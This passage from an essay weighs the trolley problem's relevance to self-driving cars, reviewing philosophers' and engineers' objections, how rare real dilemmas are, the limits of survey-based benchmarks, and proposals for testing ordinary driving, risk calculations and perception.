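David Twohig, whom the French motoring site Caradisiac describes as a former department head at the robotaxi company Waymo, rejects the dilemma altogether (*Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, 2026). He said that journalists and philosophers discuss it but engineers do not, because a self-driving car must never get into such a situation. He said engineers design the car to avoid it and never to react too late, as a human might. Caradisiac reports that Volvo Autonomous Solutions also disputes that the dilemma is realistic.

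Twohig is describing a design goal that cars do not always meet. The Uber car in Tempe and the Cruise car in San Francisco both reacted too late, although neither was a Waymo and both companies later changed their software. A car also can't control what other people do. In Keeling's example, a bus swerves into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge, and the car can only hit the bus or the side of the bridge.

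Others have made the objection on moral grounds. Nyholm describes a lecture in which the novelist Dorothy Allison discussed a case with one lifeboat and two groups of people in the water. She refused to choose between them and said the proper question was why there were not more lifeboats. The philosopher Allen Wood thought this more sensible than most of what philosophers say about such cases. Allison's question and Twohig's goal are good guides for equipping ships and designing cars, but a car that has failed to avoid the situation still has to do something.

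The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that a car could ever face a real trolley choice. As Keeling summarises the argument, a car slow enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to be in a deadly dilemma, and a car fast enough to be in one is unlikely to have enough control. The stopping distances worked out earlier suggest that a car moving too fast to stop may still have some control. At 30 m/s on a dry road, a car cannot stop for an obstacle 50 metres ahead but can still steer around it. If somebody is in the space beside the obstacle, the car faces a dilemma. Skidding would reduce its control, which is one of Davnall's reasons for braking in a straight line.

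Himmelreich's argument is more convincing if the dilemma requires both options to lead to certain death. In the worked example, neither collision was certain to happen or likely to kill anyone, but the choice still affected who was likely to be hurt.

### How rare is rare?

The World Economic Forum article *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* lists the conditions for a driver to face a real trolley problem. The driver must notice the coming collision in time to consider other paths, there must be only one other path and it must also lead to a fatal collision, and the driver must still be able to steer onto it. The article calls this combination "vanishingly unlikely".

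Even very unlikely events happen if people drive far enough. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?*, a blog post, cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a trolley case arose once every 12 billion miles, there would be about 1,000 a year. That rate is only an illustration, so the result doesn't show how many cases actually occur. Even 1,000 cases worldwide would be few compared with the roughly 40,200 deaths on American roads in 2016, a figure quoted in the World Economic Forum article, so a designer who wanted to save lives would start with ordinary crashes.

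The article also states that trolley-like collisions never appear in the news or in court decisions. That claim predates the robotaxi services of the mid-2020s, and it would be weak evidence anyway, because crash reports rarely contain enough information to identify a dilemma. A report may record who was hurt, where, and at what speed, but an investigator would also need to know which other trajectories the car could have followed, who was near them, and what probabilities the software had calculated. The NTSB could reconstruct part of this for the Tempe crash because it had the software's records.

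Without such records, a reader can overlook a trade-off the car made or infer one it didn't make. If a car moves closer to a cyclist to avoid a pedestrian and hits neither, it has shifted risk from the pedestrian to the cyclist, but there is no crash to report. If it hits the cyclist, it may seem to have chosen to hit her instead of the pedestrian when it never detected her.

Fleet-wide statistics do not solve this problem. Robotaxi companies publish safety claims, such as Waymo's that its cars are "already making roads safer", and Zipper (2026), writing for Bloomberg, is sceptical of the enthusiasm around them. Whoever is right, a crash rate per mile does not show in which crashes the car had a choice.

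The early crashes in Nyholm's account mostly point to errors in prediction, detection and classification rather than a choice between victims. In 2016, a Google car collided with a bus, and Google promised to make its software better at predicting what buses do. The same year, a man died when his Tesla, driving on Autopilot, hit a white truck that its sensors had failed to distinguish from the bright sky. The Uber car in Tempe detected a woman but misclassified her. These are only a few crashes, and people remember them because something went conspicuously wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often dilemmas occur.

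Keeling thinks it doesn't matter for his purpose how often cars will meet trolley cases. Concluding that trolley cases are irrelevant because cars will not meet them requires the extra premise that a case is relevant only if it will happen. He rejects that premise because a car may kill someone, or let someone die, in a situation that looks nothing like a trolley case. His reply defends using the dilemma in moral theory, but it gives engineers no reason to stage the dilemma on a test track.

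### A test without an answer key

In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of data and a way of scoring systems on it. LaCroix's example is a program that labels 85% of a standard collection of photographs correctly. People can check what a photograph shows, so the score measures something definite. For trolley cases, researchers usually rely on survey answers instead. LaCroix notes that a month after the Moral Machine paper came out, three of its authors published a proposal to automate ethical decisions by combining people's votes.

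LaCroix calls it a category mistake to use the dilemma as a test of machine ethics. A philosopher writes a dilemma to have no clear solution, changes the details until people's intuitions change, and then looks for an explanation. The result is a conditional claim that if people have certain intuitions, a certain principle explains them. Foot's distinction between positive and negative duties may explain why people judge the driver and the judge differently, but the comparison does not establish what either should do.

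This may be too strong for some cases. Foot needed her readers to be confident that the judge must not frame an innocent man, and LaCroix cites surveys in which a large majority would pull the switch. A tester could use only cases where nearly everyone agrees, but those would be the easiest cases, and the score would still measure agreement.

Someone who doesn't believe in moral facts could say that public approval is the best standard available. LaCroix grants this, but objects when researchers measure approval and present it as ethics. A company could then advertise a car as ethical because its choices match those of the average survey respondent.

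"The Moral Machine Experiment" gives a practical reason for asking the public. If people dislike how self-driving cars behave, they may refuse to use them, however good the ethicists' arguments were. The philosopher John Harris replies, in Nyholm's summary, that society should settle questions of life and death through slow moral and legal deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons. Both could be right if engineers used surveys to find out what people will tolerate and left lawmakers to decide what is permissible.

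A dilemma can also expose faults that a tester can recognise without knowing the right answer. One such fault is inconsistency. A language model may change its answer when the prompt is reworded, and a vision model may change its answer when the dilemma is shown as a picture. A developer would want to know why the answer changed, even if the dilemma has no right answer.

Goodall also uses dilemmas as edge cases. He describes a proposed car that ranks its rules: avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second, and objects third. When a crash with another vehicle is likely, this car might accelerate for a 1% chance of getting past, even though braking would make the collision slow and much milder. The designer can recognise this as a fault without deciding between Foot and Thomson.

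### Designing for every kind of drive

Basl and Behrends argue that even if philosophers agreed on the answer to a dilemma, a designer shouldn't simply program a self-driving car to give that answer. These cars rely on machine learning, at least for detection, and developers have to decide what examples to train it on. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers arguing about this. One wants to leave out unavoidable accidents because they are so rare. The other thinks the car has to get them right anyway. The first replies that too many such examples could make the car worse at ordinary driving, or even cause more accidents.

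In an invented example, training cars on dilemmas would save four more people in each of 10 dilemmas a year, or 40 people, but would also make ordinary driving slightly worse and cause 60 more deaths. Leaving out this training would save 20 lives overall. A designer who had learned from the trolley case to save the greater number should therefore leave it out, even though the car would then sometimes hit five people instead of one.

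This argument depends on whether the training really has that drawback, which Basl and Behrends only suppose. Li and Okhrin's simulated car had lower average risks when its training replayed dangerous moments more often, so practice with rare events can help. However, those moments came from recorded traffic and were not forced choices between victims. The argument also matters less for a planner like Geisslinger and colleagues', which compares trajectories with an explicit formula. A designer can change a weight in the formula without retraining the detector, though the new weight will still affect ordinary driving.

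Himmelreich also objects that trolley cases suit a car that follows explicit rules, while engineers increasingly use neural networks that learn their behaviour from data. Keeling accepts this as a decisive objection to algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted action. But he thinks philosophers can explain what makes an action right without writing the procedure a car should follow. A utilitarian, for example, may believe that the best action is the one with the best results and still advise people to act on habits of gratitude and kindness. Engineers could use the philosophers' explanation when they choose training data or safety limits.

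Himmelreich also objects that a trolley case calls for one person's moral judgment when society needs a compromise between people who disagree. Keeling agrees that the public has to accept the outcome but doesn't think acceptance is enough, since a majority could approve of something immoral.

Thought experiments can be about policies as well as single choices. In 1996, Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance. Its programmers have to choose in advance whether it will always or never get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible when that means hitting pedestrians. They are choosing for every journey the ambulance will make, which is closer to what the two programmers are arguing about. Kamm thinks, though, that the ethics of real self-driving cars differs from what interested her in that case.

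### Tests of ordinary driving

Goodall would begin with decisions that look too small to be moral. He cites a Google patent in which a car has stopped behind a large truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. It could move into the left lane to see better, at some risk. The patent multiplies how bad each possible event is by its probability:

| Possible event | Badness | Probability | Penalty |
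|---|---|---|---|
| Large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Car hits a pedestrian who runs out | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Car loses its current camera view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Car loses another sensor's view | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |

The penalties add up to 8, so the car should move only if a better view of the light is worth more than 8. If the car is going to turn right, changing lanes adds another 50. Goodall warns that the numbers are only examples. But someone at a real company would have to make judgments like the one in the patent, where hitting a pedestrian is five times as bad as being hit by an oncoming vehicle.

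Small decisions can also be unfair in ways that a tester could notice only by comparing crash rates over millions of miles. If cars keep a larger gap behind heavy vehicles, because a collision with one does more damage, they may run into light vehicles slightly more often. Because light cars are often cheap, the extra crashes could mainly affect people with low incomes, as Goodall points out.

In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, De Freitas and his co-authors call arguments based on the dilemmas "too contrived to be of practical use" and say that such arguments should not inform engineering or policy. In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) propose testing cars for common sense instead. A human who passes a driving test has met only a few situations, and examiners assume that common sense will cover the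 rest. The paper argues that a car probably should not get the same benefit of the doubt. Perceptive Automata, a company that one of the co-authors helped found, says in a press release, *Co-Founder Dr. Sam Anthony and Colleagues Publish Paper Outlining Common Sense Rules* (2021), that tests of the rules of the road should include driving common sense.

Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas Instilling Human Common Sense Aboard Autonomous Vehicles* gives six criteria: a car should be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. An examiner might apply them at a crossing where a parked van hides part of the pavement. The car should slow down enough to stop if someone steps out, and early enough for a person at the kerb to see what it is doing. It shouldn't brake so hard that its passengers lurch forward, or wait for minutes when nobody is there. It should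 behave in much the same way at similar crossings, and its developers should be able to explain afterwards why it slowed.

The criteria can conflict. Slowing for every parked van is safer but less comfortable, and on a busy street it may not be reasonable. An examiner would need to decide how much delay is worth a small reduction in risk, the kind of value judgment the trolley case was supposed to be about. The crossing has the advantage that cars encounter one every day, so testers can collect plenty of evidence on the effects of a particular setting.

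Other researchers have also turned to ordinary traffic. *Goodness behind a wheel* studies moral judgment with realistic traffic simulations, and *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* proposes training cars to imitate the practical wisdom of good drivers. That proposal is meant especially for systems that learn to drive by copying humans, and it requires only that the car behave as if it were virtuous. An interviewee in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* says the real problem is what a car should do when it cannot meet its obligations to its passengers and all other road users at once. The interviewee calls the idea of deciding whose life is more valuable "deeply flawed".

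### Putting perception into the test

A car can pass a driving test for the wrong reason. If it brakes for two people, it may have counted both, counted only one, or reacted to a shadow. A tester could instead check each of LaCroix's four crosswalk steps (detecting, recognising, predicting and responding) separately. Checking detection alone would not be enough, because the Uber car in Tempe detected the pedestrian but still hit her.

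The studies described earlier suggest how to score the first three steps. Testers can compare miss rates for adults and children, and for people hidden in different ways. They can also check whether a network's predictions are as uncertain as they should be.

Goodall's lane change shows why testers need to check the car's probabilities as well as its final action. If the car correctly calculates a 98% probability that its blind spot is clear, there should be a vehicle there in about 20 of 1,000 such cases. If testers find 40, the risk of changing lanes is twice what the car calculated, even though the blind spot was clear 96% of the time. A short test drive would probably not reveal the difference.

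Goodall recommends risk management partly because investigators could ask for the car's calculations after a crash or near miss and trace how it made its decision. They could then tell whether it had underestimated the chance of hitting someone or given too little weight to that person's injury. He contrasts this with black-box machine learning, where investigators may have no such calculations to examine.
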